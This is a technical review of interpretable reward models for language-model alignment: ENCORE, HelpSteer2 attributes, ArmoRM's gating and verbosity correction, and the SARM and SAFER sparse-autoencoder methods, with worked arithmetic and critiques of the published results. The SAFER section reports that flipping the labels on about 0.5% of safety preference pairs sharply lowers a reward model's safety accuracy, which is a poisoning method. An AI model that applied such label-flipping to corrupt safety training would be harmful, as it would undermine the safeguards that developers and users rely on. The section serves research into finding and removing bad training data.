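| Chosen per prompt by a gating network | 86.0% | not reported |
| Equal | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Random | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| One random rule at a time | 76.4% | 78.1% |

ENCORE scores highest with both models. With Llama 3.1, most of its lead over equal weights comes from one of the five tasks, which uses prompts that a model should not answer. ENCORE scores 91.9% on that task, and equal weights score 79.4%. Random weights come within 4.3 points of the best result with one model and 2.5 with the other, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the weights are right. Li and colleagues didn't train a policy with the reward model.

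### Small weights and noisy ratings

The formula for *ENCORE*'s weights can measure at most the reliability of the rules, because it contains no information about which responses people preferred. *ENCORE* nevertheless describes the weights as showing the rules' "relative importance and reliability". A rule against revealing private information could matter a great deal to users and still get a small weight because the judge rates it erratically.

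Weights fitted to human preferences have a milder form of this problem. Li and colleagues remark that any rule with a large noisy component will have a weaker gradient, even if it is partly informative. In a least-squares regression, for example, suppose that privacy and politeness matter equally to people and vary independently. If the politeness ratings are exact but half of the variance in the privacy ratings is random error, the fitted weight for privacy will be half the weight for politeness. Someone reading those weights would conclude that people care half as much about privacy as about politeness, when the difference comes only from error in the privacy ratings.

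Because the weight is small, a policy trained on this reward would still get less reward for protecting privacy. The weight can therefore help explain what the policy learned, even if it is misleading about what people value. To tell whether the weight is small because privacy matters little to people or because the privacy ratings are noisy, a developer needs a separate measure of the ratings' reliability, such as how often two judges agree on the same responses.

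Coherence has a lower weight than correctness in both HelpSteer2 reward models. Coherence may matter less, but annotators also agreed much less about it, with a kappa of 0.43 against 0.79 for correctness. It may also have rarely distinguished one response from another, because responses averaged 3.64 out of 4 on it. Any of these could lower the weight, and the table of weights alone can't separate them.

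### Four aspects with equal weights

In *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on a reward built from rated attributes. Their reward model, a small RoBERTa network, scores politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety from 0 to 1, and the reward gives each score a weight of 1. The researchers used 7,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers and held back 1,000 of them for evaluation.

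The training algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the policy writes several responses, four in most of these runs. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The policy then becomes more likely to write responses like those above average and less likely to write responses like those below. Average scores changed as follows:

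| Policy | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | +0.11 | +0.04 | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| 7B | +0.10 | +0.03 | +0.07 | +0.20 |
| 14B | +0.08 | +0.03 | +0.04 | +0.18 |

Scores rose on every aspect, as expected from the positive weights, but safety gained six to seven times as much as meaningfulness. The researchers suggest that meaningfulness had less room to improve because it started higher. Starting scores can't be the whole explanation, because in the 7B model safety gained twice as much as politeness, even though they started at nearly the same score (0.62 and 0.61).

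Another explanation is GRPO's arithmetic, in which an aspect affects the update only to the extent that it differs among the responses to a prompt. Suppose two responses refuse a dangerous request and two comply. The refusals score 0.9 on safety and 0.70 on meaningfulness, while the compliant responses score 0.2 and 0.75. Each response is then 0.35 away from the group average on safety but only 0.025 away on meaningfulness, so safety counts fourteen times as much despite the equal weights. Prompts chosen to provoke unsafe answers probably produce many groups like this. The covariance formula describes the same effect in general terms, but the researchers didn't report how the aspects varied or correlated within prompts, so we can't check whether it predicts the sizes of the gains.

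The same reward model provided both the training reward and these scores, and training had no KL penalty, so some of the gains may reflect the policy learning to score well with that particular model. In a small human check, three annotators compared the original and trained 7B models' answers to 100 prompts, preferring the trained version 72% of the time and the original 10%. This supports an overall improvement, but not the separate gains on each aspect.

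Li, Li and colleagues also trained the 0.5B policy on a reward model that predicts only the combined score. Safety reached 0.72, compared with 0.70 before, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 from its starting point instead of rising by 0.04, and the policy refused slightly too often. They conclude that predicting separate aspects helps balance the objectives. It's not obvious why it would, because the policy receives one number per response either way, and both reward models learned to predict the same total. The result could come from differences in the two models' errors or from chance variation between training runs. The researchers also didn't vary the weights, which would have directly tested whether giving an aspect more weight makes its score rise more.

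### Use in 2025 and 2026

NVIDIA moved towards single scores soon after HelpSteer2. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected direct preferences between the paired responses in HelpSteer2 and retrained their reward models on Llama 3.1 70B. A model that predicted only helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one that predicted all five attributes. Their best model, at 94.1%, was the helpfulness-only model trained further on the preferences with a variant of the Bradley-Terry loss. The other four attributes apparently did not improve accuracy, although the researchers acknowledge that these attributes give more insight into a response. NVIDIA's *Model Overview* for the resulting reward model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, describes it as predicting the quality of a response.

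Rated attributes remain in use for filtering training data. NVIDIA's *Reward Models*, a documentation page for its data-preparation software NeMo Curator, still lists the five-attribute 340B model in 2026, along with a 34B model that scores helpfulness, correctness and coherence. However, NVIDIA has deprecated its hosted version of the 340B model, according to its *nemotron-4-340b-reward* page. In research, ENCORE and the four-aspect GRPO model both belong to this period. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) instead uses the HelpSteer2 ratings as varied preference targets to test how well a language model can adapt to each.

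## Nineteen attributes with prompt-dependent weights: ArmoRM

ArmoRM, short for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model, scores nineteen attributes and computes new weights for each prompt, whereas NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 reward models apply the same five weights to every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that fixed weights are too rigid. Safety should get a large weight when a prompt could easily draw an unsafe answer. For a maths question, safety hardly matters and helpfulness should count for most.

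### Nineteen heads on a frozen network

ArmoRM starts from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B. The researchers dropped its reward head and froze everything else, so the network still turns each prompt and response into the same 4,096 numbers as before. On top they put nineteen linear heads, one per attribute, and fitted them to ratings from eight datasets:

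| Dataset | Examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | A single score |
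| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | A judge model's rating |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | Shares UltraFeedback's instruction following |

The researchers rescaled all the ratings to between 0 and 1 and minimised the squared error. Because the network was frozen, this amounted to nineteen separate linear regressions, which they ran on an ordinary processor. Each regression used only the examples rated for its attribute, and HelpSteer examples, for instance, have no rating for code style. The code-readability head therefore learned only from answers about code, although ArmoRM computes a code-readability score for every response, including poems.

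Some of the attributes nearly repeat each other. Helpfulness appears twice, once as rated by 200 people in the United States for HelpSteer and once as rated by GPT-4 for UltraFeedback. HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. The researchers kept these attributes separate because the judges followed different rubrics. This preserves the source of each rating, but it also creates near-duplicates like those in HelpSteer2.

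### Subtracting verbosity

Wang, Xiong and colleagues found that most of the attributes were highly correlated with verbosity. Any weighted average of them would then favour wordy answers, so they corrected each attribute before combining them:

r′ᵢ = rᵢ − λᵢ · r_verbose

Here r_verbose is the score from the HelpSteer verbosity head, and λᵢ is a fixed number for attribute i, chosen so that the corrected score has zero Spearman correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Spearman's correlation compares how two scores rank the responses and ignores the sizes of the gaps between scores.

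### A gate that sets the weights

The gating network takes the network's internal representation of the prompt alone, so its weights can't depend on the response. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units, and a softmax function turns its nineteen outputs into positive weights that add up to 1. Writing gᵢ(x) for the weight of attribute i on prompt x, the final reward is

R(x, y) = Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · r′ᵢ(x, y)

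To train the gate, the researchers also froze the heads and minimised the Bradley-Terry loss on about a million comparisons from ten preference datasets. They multiplied the reward by a learned scaling factor that started at 100. Some scaling is necessary because a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1 varies very little. Without scaling, a lead of 0.03 would give the higher-scoring response only a 51% chance of being preferred. Multiplying the lead by 100 raises that chance to 95%.

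The ratings therefore determine what each head measures, and the comparisons determine how much weight each head gets. If safety gets a low weight on maths questions, that is because low weights there helped to predict which responses won, not because anyone specified it.

### One prompt, start to finish

Suppose a user asks whether it's all right to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. Response A is brief, warns that the two can interact and suggests asking a pharmacist. Response B is a long, friendly guide to dosage that leaves out the warning. Their invented verbosity scores are 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses only three other attributes, and verbosity enters the calculation only through the correction.

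| Attribute | Weight | λ | A, before and after correction | B, before and after correction | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 → 0.50 | 0.80 → 0.45 | +0.015 |
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.42 | +0.090 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.50 → 0.43 | +0.180 |
| Reward | | | 0.718 | 0.433 | +0.285 |

Response B starts out ahead on helpfulness, but the correction takes 0.35 off its score and only 0.10 off A's, which puts A narrowly in front. Collecting all the verbosity terms gives verbosity's overall weight for this prompt:

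−Σᵢ gᵢλᵢ = −(0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1) = −0.31

If the gate had put 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.1 on each of the others, this weight would have been −0.45. The penalty on verbosity therefore changes from prompt to prompt, even though the λs are fixed. With those gate weights, the correction would have decided the outcome, since B would win by 0.76 to 0.65 without it and A would win by 0.56 to 0.445 with it.

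### Results on RewardBench

ArmoRM went to the top of the RewardBench leaderboard when it came out. The paper compares it with the model that supplied its frozen network and with NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter HelpSteer2 model (the overall score also includes a fifth category at half weight):

| Model | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
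| Bradley-Terry model (FsfairX) | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 89.3 | 95.8 | 87.1 | 91.5 | 93.7 |

It is impressive that ArmoRM nearly matched a model forty times its size. The researchers credit the gain over FsfairX to their design, but the paper doesn't include experiments that would isolate the design's effect, such as testing the same nineteen heads with fixed weights, or a single new head trained on the same million comparisons. The gate's training data included 80,000 pairs of maths solutions, which may explain some of the improvement in reasoning. In the ENCORE experiments on safety rules, a gating network beat equal weights by only half a point.

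ArmoRM isn't among the 21 leading models in the RewardBench 2 table that Malik and colleagues published in 2025, where scores range from 84.1% down to 72.5%. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, which uses an ArmoRM-style gate to combine HelpSteer2's five attributes, came seventeenth with 73.9%. Researchers still use ArmoRM in 2026 as a ready-made measuring tool. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses its helpfulness and honesty heads separately as stand-ins for human preferences, bypassing the gate. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests it and four other reward models for social bias.

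### What the weights explain

In a blog post about ArmoRM, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue for decomposing rewards. They imagine a reward model in which length accounts for 60% of a score. With an ordinary reward model, a developer might notice the problem only after training, when the policy has become long-winded. If length is a visible component, the developer can find the problem before training and remove it.

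This is a good argument, and ArmoRM provides some evidence for it. The researchers found that most of their attributes tracked verbosity, and they subtracted it before anyone trained a policy. A developer can also subtract a length penalty from an ordinary reward model, as Lamparth and colleagues did, but ArmoRM allows a finer correction, which might subtract a lot from helpfulness and almost nothing from safety. Anyone with the model can edit the λs, which form a small matrix, without retraining it. For any prompt, a user can print the overall weight on verbosity and check that it is negative.

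The model card that Wang, Xiong and colleagues wrote for ArmoRM has a short program that does this. It scores a list of synonyms for "beautiful" and checks that the nineteen attribute scores, multiplied by their weights, add up to the final reward. The sum holds by construction, so the explanation is faithful to the score. The program then prints the three largest weights:

| Attribute | Weight after correction |
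|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The weight on verbosity is negative, as the researchers promised. But the largest weight by far is on code complexity, even though the prompt is a question about synonyms and involves no code. That head learned only from code, so its output here is an extrapolation. Presumably it picks up some general property of responses that helps predict which one people prefer, but "code complexity" is the wrong name for it. This is a single prompt and may be unusual, but the researchers don't seem to have chosen it for its weights, since the program's comments call it a random sample from HelpSteer.

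The program prints weights, and a large weight doesn't show that an attribute decided anything. If two responses are equally safe, safety contributes nothing to the choice between them, even with a weight of 0.9. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, examined this problem in similar reward models that have twenty unnamed heads on a frozen network. They described each head in two ways, using either the prompts on which it had the largest weight or the comparisons to which it contributed most. A head's contribution to a comparison is

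gₖ(x) · [ rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻) ]

which is the same calculation as the last column of the ibuprofen table. On comparisons from Reddit, a head and the full model favoured the same response in 78% of the examples selected by weight and 93% of those selected by contribution. Someone who describes a head by its high-weight prompts will therefore often be looking at choices that the head opposed.

Contributions also have limits as explanations. Removing a head is an intervention, so it tests whether an explanation matches what caused the model's choice. When Wang, Mu and colleagues removed a head, the choice changed in only about 8% of the examples, however they had selected them. In a version trained without the terms that push the heads apart, all twenty heads learned nearly the same direction, and removing one changed the choice in 0.02% of the examples. ArmoRM's attributes overlap considerably,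 so removing one of its two helpfulness heads might well change very little. Running the same test on ArmoRM would take little compute.

The attributes may not explain how FsfairX scored responses. Each head shows that a linear function of the frozen network's output predicts a rating, but not that FsfairX used that function, because ArmoRM discarded FsfairX's reward head. The two models also behave differently, with ArmoRM 11.7 points more accurate than FsfairX on hard chat and 2.5 points less accurate on ordinary chat. A small weight on verbosity in ArmoRM is therefore not evidence about how much FsfairX favours long answers. Explaining FsfairX would require predicting its scores from the nineteen attributes and reporting how much of the variation in those scores they fail to predict.

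The gate has 4,096 inputs, three hidden layers and about 6.3 million parameters, roughly eighty times as many as the nineteen heads combined. For any one prompt, ArmoRM is equivalent to an ordinary linear reward head, but the gate changes that head's direction with every new prompt. For this reason, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, doesn't try to fold the gate into a single direction. A developer can read the weights but has no comparable way to find out why the gate produced them. If safety gets a weight of 0.05 on a question about medication, the developer can see that something may be wrong, but not what in the prompt caused it. The 2024 paper doesn't analyse the weights by type of prompt, so it doesn't show whether the gate follows the pattern that motivated it, with large safety weights on dangerous prompts and small ones on maths.

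### Whether the correction would stop a policy from padding

The λs remove the correlation between each attribute and verbosity across all of UltraFeedback, but training depends on the covariance within each prompt, over the policy's own responses. Suppose, for example, that among answers to the same question, helpfulness rises by 0.5 for each unit of verbosity. Across questions, average helpfulness falls by 0.1 for each unit of average verbosity, because hard questions get longer and less helpful answers. If verbosity varies as much between questions as within them, the pooled slope is 0.2, halfway between the two. Subtracting 0.2 times verbosity brings the pooled Pearson correlation to zero. But within each question, corrected helpfulness still rises by 0.3 per unit of verbosity, so a policy trained on it would become wordier.

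Spearman's correlation adds a complication that has nothing to do with pooling. Take five answers to a single prompt:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Corrected helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The rank correlation is exactly zero, because the reversed order of the first four answers cancels out the fifth. The ordinary correlation is 0.74, and training would favour the wordiest answer. A method that sets rank correlation to zero would leave this attribute unchanged.

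The gate could also undo part of the correction, since the researchers trained it afterwards. If people in the ten preference datasets tended to choose longer answers, the Bradley-Terry loss would favour whichever attributes still rose with length for a given prompt. To keep the policy's verbosity steady at the start of training, a developer would need

Σᵢ gᵢ(x) · Cov(r′ᵢ, r_verbose) = 0

for each prompt x, with the covariance taken over the policy's own answers. Nothing in ArmoRM's training enforces this.

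The frozen network was also already biased towards style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on correct and incorrect answers written in different styles. FsfairX was right 86.5% of the time when the correct answer had the more appealing style (more detailed, or formatted with headings and lists), and 43.3% of the time when the incorrect answer did. ArmoRM's heads work from the same 4,096 numbers. They might separate substance from style better than the old reward head did, but the subtraction would remove the whole style effect only if the verbosity head captured all of it. For the list of synonyms, that head predicted a verbosity of 1.3 on HelpSteer's scale from 0 to 4, while the human rating was 2.

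The correction can also subtract too much. It treats all correlation with verbosity as bias, but a good explanation of code may need the extra sentences. Setting the correlation to zero removes credit for useful detail as well as for padding.

### Policies trained on ArmoRM's preferences

Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained no policy in their paper, but other researchers soon did. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a variant of DPO that needs no reference model and divides a response's log-probability by its length. The researchers had Llama 3 8B Instruct write several answers to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Llama on the resulting preferences. They first used an older reward model, PairRM, then switched to ArmoRM in July 2024. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4's. These rates are statistically adjusted for the judge's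 bias toward long answers. GSM8K tests school maths.

| Ranked by | Training method | Adjusted win rate | Change in answer length | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | 26.0% | | 68.7% |
| PairRM | DPO | 40.3% | −2% | 49.8% |
| PairRM | SimPO | 44.7% | −5% | 50.7% |
| ArmoRM | DPO | 48.2% | +4% | 54.5% |
| ArmoRM | SimPO | 53.7% | −7% | 55.7% |
| ArmoRM | CPO | 34.1% | +9% | 67.8% |

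ArmoRM's rankings clearly produced better policies than PairRM's by this measure. Answer length also stayed within 10% of its starting value, whereas it more than doubled in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT run. This is consistent with the verbosity correction working, but lengths also barely changed with PairRM, and they depended more on the training method than on the reward model. Testing whether the correction made a difference would require ranking the same answers again with every λ set to zero, retraining, and comparing the lengths.

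The maths results suggest that a reward model can be a poor guide to how a policy trained on it will perform. ArmoRM scored 97.3% on RewardBench's reasoning category, but the policies trained on its rankings with DPO and SimPO lost 13 or 14 points on GSM8K. Policies trained with PairRM lost even more, so ArmoRM probably wasn't the cause. CPO, which adds a term for imitating the preferred answers, lost less than a point with ArmoRM. ArmoRM's weights were identical in all three runs, so they can't explain the difference.

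Researchers were still training policies this way two years later. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) trains Gemma 2 9B on preferences labelled by ArmoRM and evaluates the results by win rate and answer length. Neither this paper nor *SimPO* reports how the trained policies score on the nineteen attributes. Running ArmoRM's attribute heads on answers from before and after training would show which attributes rose and whether the gate had weighted those attributes most.

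## Sparse features inside reward models: SARM and SAFER

ArmoRM's heads measure only the nineteen qualities its makers chose in advance, so they cannot show when a reward depends on something else, such as the way an answer ends. Without using human ratings, sparse autoencoders find thousands of recurring patterns, or features, in a model's internal activations, and researchers name them afterwards.

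Two projects by overlapping groups at the University of Science and Technology of China apply this idea to reward models. SARM is a new reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features, while SAFER looks for features in an existing reward model.

### The TopK sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, the activation (4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B). A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model has many more concepts to represent than numbers to represent them with. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation as a much longer list of features, almost all of which are zero for any given text. For an activation a, its encoder computes

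z = TopK( W_enc (a − b) )

where b is a learned offset and W_enc is a matrix with one row per feature. Each row produces a strength for its feature. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the others to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from the features that remain:

â = W_dec z + b

Training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimise the squared error ‖a − â‖². Since only K features can contribute to each reconstruction, a feature is most useful if it stands for something that recurs across many texts. Researchers hope these recurring things will be concepts that people recognise, but minimising the error doesn't guarantee this.

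Suppose four features have strengths 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 and −0.3, and K is 2. TopK turns these into 0.9, 0, 0.5 and 0. If the second strength rises to 0.6, the third feature drops to zero although its own strength hasn't changed. An explanation built from TopK features can therefore lose a feature because another one became stronger.

### A reward model made of features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) build SARM (Sparse Autoencoder-enhanced Reward Model) in two stages. The paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

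The first stage trains a sparse autoencoder on activations from an ordinary Llama 3 model, using 50 million text sequences from the web. The researchers recorded activations halfway up the network and only at the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark. Earlier research had found distinctive activations there, and the researchers hoped to capture the meaning of whole sentences instead of single words. They used 16 times as many features as the activation has dimensions and set K to 3/64 of the number of dimensions. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, that gives 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once.

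In the second stage, they discarded the decoder and every layer above the middle of the network, then attached a linear head directly to the features:

r(x, y) = Σᵢ zᵢ wᵢ

Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i at the last token of the response, and wᵢ is its weight. The researchers froze the encoder and trained the weights and the layers below the encoder on about 80,000 preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Unlike training on HelpSteer2, this requires no attribute ratings.

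SARM's score is an exact sum of feature contributions because SARM removes the model's upper layers. Those layers would have processed the features nonlinearly, so no single weight could have given a feature's effect on the reward. Without them, each active feature adds zᵢwᵢ to the score, which is the sum of at most 192 such contributions. The explanation is therefore faithful to the score by construction, as it is for ArmoRM.

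### What the accuracy results show

Zhang and colleagues tested SARM-4B, the version built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama, on RewardBench 2. They also tried two variants. In one, they trained the autoencoder on every token instead of only the last token of each sentence. In the other, they replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size.

| Model | Overall | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
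|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM-4B | 73.6 | 68.5 | 42.5 | 63.9 | 91.3 | 96.0 | 79.6 |
| Every-token pretraining | 71.5 | 68.0 | 40.6 | 62.3 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Random encoder | 68.4 | 65.7 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 88.9 | 88.2 | 64.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 69.7 | 40.6 | 60.1 | 94.2 | 94.1 | 71.7 |
| ArmoRM | 66.5 | 65.7 | 41.9 | 66.1 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 66.3 |

SARM-4B scored higher than every other model in the paper's comparison, although Malik and colleagues had already published higher scores. The result is still good for half a network, and it suggests that a reward model can be built this way without losing much accuracy. The paper doesn't test a plain linear head on the same half-network, which would have shown whether the sparse features raise or lower accuracy.

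SARM scores 5.2 points lower with a random encoder, which the SARM paper interprets as evidence that the model relies on structured, interpretable features. The drop shows that pretraining the encoder helps, though nearly half of it comes from the ties domain. The random version is slightly better at maths and still beats ArmoRM overall. Presumably the layers below the encoder can adapt to whichever one is used, even if its features were initially meaningless.

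Accuracy also depends very little on which set of features the reward model uses. In versions built from the 3-billion-parameter Llama, raising K from 48 to 240 moved the overall benchmark score from 62.0 to 62.9. Lengthening the list of features from 8 to 32 times the length of the activation kept the score between 62.5 and 63.9. One of these models would explain a reward score with up to 48 parts and another with up to 240, and benchmark accuracy is no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

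### Reading the labels against their examples

To name the features, Zhang and colleagues ran the trained SARM on RM-Bench, collected texts that activated each feature, and had GPT-4o describe what the texts had in common. The paper prints ten features with three or so examples each. Here are six of them:

| Feature | Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | Some of the texts that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
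| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 | A chemistry answer; a sentence about reusable, modular code |
| 5500 | General advice | +7.63 | The same sentence about code; a book recommendation that ends "Happy reading!" |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 | A warning about sensitive information in emails; "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask" |
| 36785 | Guidance and support | +3.60 | An offer to help with something else; a sentence about storytelling techniques |
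| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A bar joke about nationalities; advice on using aliases |
| 34669 | Risk-taking and consequences | −8.85 | Remarks on the risks of stealing |

Most of the examples fit their labels reasonably well, especially for the features with negative weights. But GPT-4o found "no clear deviations" in the examples for feature 60427, and one of those examples is a polite closing line that could end an answer on any topic.

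That line has at least two possible explanations. SARM reads its features at the last token of a response, and that token's activation can carry information from all the preceding text, so the feature may respond to a careful answer about privacy that happened to end with this line. It may also respond to the closing line itself. The examples in the paper don't show which explanation is right, and each would lead to a different trait in a policy. If the feature responds to careful answers, its positive weight would encourage more of them. If it responds to the closing line, the policy would learn to end every answer with an offer of further help, and someone who had read only "ethical considerations, +7.06" would have predicted the wrong trait. Feature 36785 is active on a very similar closing line and also has a positive weight, so such offers might be rewarded twice.

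The labels also overlap. A single sentence about code activates both "calculations and programming" and "general advice", so an explanation could list two reasons for a high reward when there is only one. Four of the paper's five negative features concern crime, and a response that explains how to burgle a house might activate several of them. Removing any one feature might then change the score very little. Near-duplicate heads cause the same problem in other decomposed reward models.

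The examples used to write a feature's label are a weak test of that label. A stricter test would measure how often a judge, given the label and some new texts, correctly predicts which texts activate the feature. The paper reports no such test, though it acknowledges that training a sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee that its features match human concepts. It also prints the examples without activation strengths, so a reader can't multiply strength by weight to see how many points a feature added.

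### Features that can change meaning during training

The argument for naming features comes from the first stage, in which each feature had to help reconstruct activations from ordinary text. The second stage drops this requirement. The encoder stays fixed, but the layers below it keep changing in whatever way makes the reward model better at predicting preferences. A feature that originally responded to discussions of privacy might come to respond to anything annotators tended to like.

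Zhang and colleagues partly solved this problem by labelling the features after the second stage. The labels therefore describe the reward model that produces the scores, and a shift in meaning should be visible in the examples. But this doesn't show that each feature still has a single meaning, and the closing lines and shared sentences are what one might expect if some no longer do. An easy check would be to run the discarded decoder on activations from the trained SARM. If it reconstructs them much worse than before, the features have drifted, and comparing labels from before and after the second stage would show which ones.

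### Rescaling a safety feature

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether editing a weight changes SARM's preferences predictably. Using the safety part of RewardBench 2, they picked the feature that activated most strongly in chosen responses relative to rejected ones and multiplied its weight by a constant. This clearly raised scores on a safety dataset but barely changed scores on an unrelated dataset. They conclude that the features are "causally controllable".

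Most of this result follows from the formula for the reward. If c is the constant and j is the feature, the score of any response changes by

(c − 1) · wⱼ · zⱼ

A response in which the feature is inactive has zⱼ = 0, so its score can't change. The researchers picked the feature because it was active on safety data, so the upward shift there was also predictable. The only new finding is that the feature is rarely active on the other dataset, which a count of its activations would also have shown. The result doesn't depend on the feature's name, since scores would have shifted by the same amounts if the feature responded to apologies or to the words "I cannot".

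Higher scores on safety data also don't mean that SARM has become better at picking the safer response. Suppose a feature's weight of 0.1 is multiplied by c = 3, and the feature has a strength of 2 in both responses to a prompt. Both scores rise by 0.4, so the gap between them, which is what the policy's training depends on, stays the same. If the feature detects a dangerous topic, it may be equally active in every response about that topic, and rescaling its weight would then have no effect on training. If it detects refusals, rescaling could make the policy refuse more often. Comparing scores between datasets doesn't distinguish these cases, because dangerous topics and refusals both appear mainly in safety data.

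The natural next step would be to train two policies, one with the original weight and one with the larger weight, and compare their answers. Neither the paper nor its appendix describes any policy training. The "superior alignment performance" in the abstract refers to accuracy on RewardBench 2.

### SAFER: from features back to the preference data

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) keep the reward model's structure unchanged in *SAFER*, which first appeared in 2025. They trained ordinary reward models from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 on about 102,000 safety-related preference pairs. They then trained a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time, to reconstruct the reward model's activations three-quarters of the way up the network. They trained it first on web text and then on the preference data.

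To find features related to safety, they added up each feature's activations over all the chosen responses (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features. C prevents rare features from getting large scores by chance. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.4, while one with totals of 3 and 1 scores only 0.02. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the 32 features that it rated 5. On a random sample of 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

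Shi and colleagues use these 32 features to score each preference pair. For each response, they add the activations of the features more common in chosen responses, subtract those of the features more common in rejected ones, and divide by the response's length. The pair's score is the chosen response's result minus the rejected response's. A high score should mean that training on the pair strongly increases the reward model's preference for safe answers.

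They tested this by swapping the chosen and rejected labels of the highest-scoring pairs and training new reward models on the altered data. For comparison, they also swapped pairs at random and pairs selected by the gap between their reward scores. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench:

| Share of pairs swapped | Selected by | Safety (1B) | Chat (1B) | Safety (3B) | Chat (3B) |
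|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 92.3 | 89.4 | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | Chance | 93.2 | 91.9 | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.5% | Reward gap | 89.9 | 88.8 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| 0.5% | SAFER | 83.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% | Chance | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% | Reward gap | 77.7 | 57.5 | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% | SAFER | 71.8 | 91.3 | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Swapping about 500 pairs out of 102,000 lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy by nine points and barely changed its chat accuracy. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs directly. Swapping 5% of the pairs based on those scores lowered safety accuracy only to 91.9%, while chat accuracy fell to 76.8%. So the features seem to identify influential pairs that a language-model judge misses.

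The reverse experiment removed the lowest-scoring pairs as probable labelling errors. Safety accuracy rose from 92.3% to between 93.1% and 94.2% for the 1B model, and from 94.9% to between 95.4% and 96.5% for the 3B model, depending on the removal rate. Removing pairs at random gave 91.2% to 93.0% for the 1B model and 94.1% to 94.7% for the 3B model. The gains from SAFER are small, but they appear at all five removal rates with both models.

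This is better evidence than rescaling a weight in SARM, because retraining could easily have failed to produce the effect. It connects a group of features to particular preference pairs, and those pairs to the reward model's later behaviour. It doesn't show that the named features are what the reward model learned from the pairs. In one high-scoring pair, for instance, the user asks for somebody's credit card details, the chosen response refuses, and the rejected one cheerfully complies. Swapping the labels reverses what the pair teaches about privacy, but also anything it teaches about apologies, refusal phrases or cheerfulness. A useful comparison would be to swap the labels on every pair in which a response beginning "I cannot" beat one that complied, which might damage the reward model just as much.

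### Chosen doesn't always mean safe

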